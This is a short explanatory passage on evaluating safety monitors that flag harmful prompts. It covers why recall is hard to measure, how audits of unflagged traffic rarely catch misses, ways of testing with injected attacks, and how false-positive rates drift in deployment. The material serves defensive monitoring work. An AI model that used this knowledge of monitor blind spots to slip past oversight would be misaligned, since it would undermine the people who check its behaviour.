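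Recall is the hardest figure to track, because reviewing flagged prompts doesn't reveal the harmful ones the detector missed. In the opening example, the detector misses five harmful prompts per million, so a random audit of 10,000 unflagged prompts would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. Reviewing prompts that score just below the threshold and inserting known attacks into the traffic are more efficient. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, alongside audits and red-teaming.

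The false-positive rate can also change even if the model doesn't, when users start asking for different things. At the same threshold, the Reflection AI probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the synthetic data and 6.9% of those from deployment.
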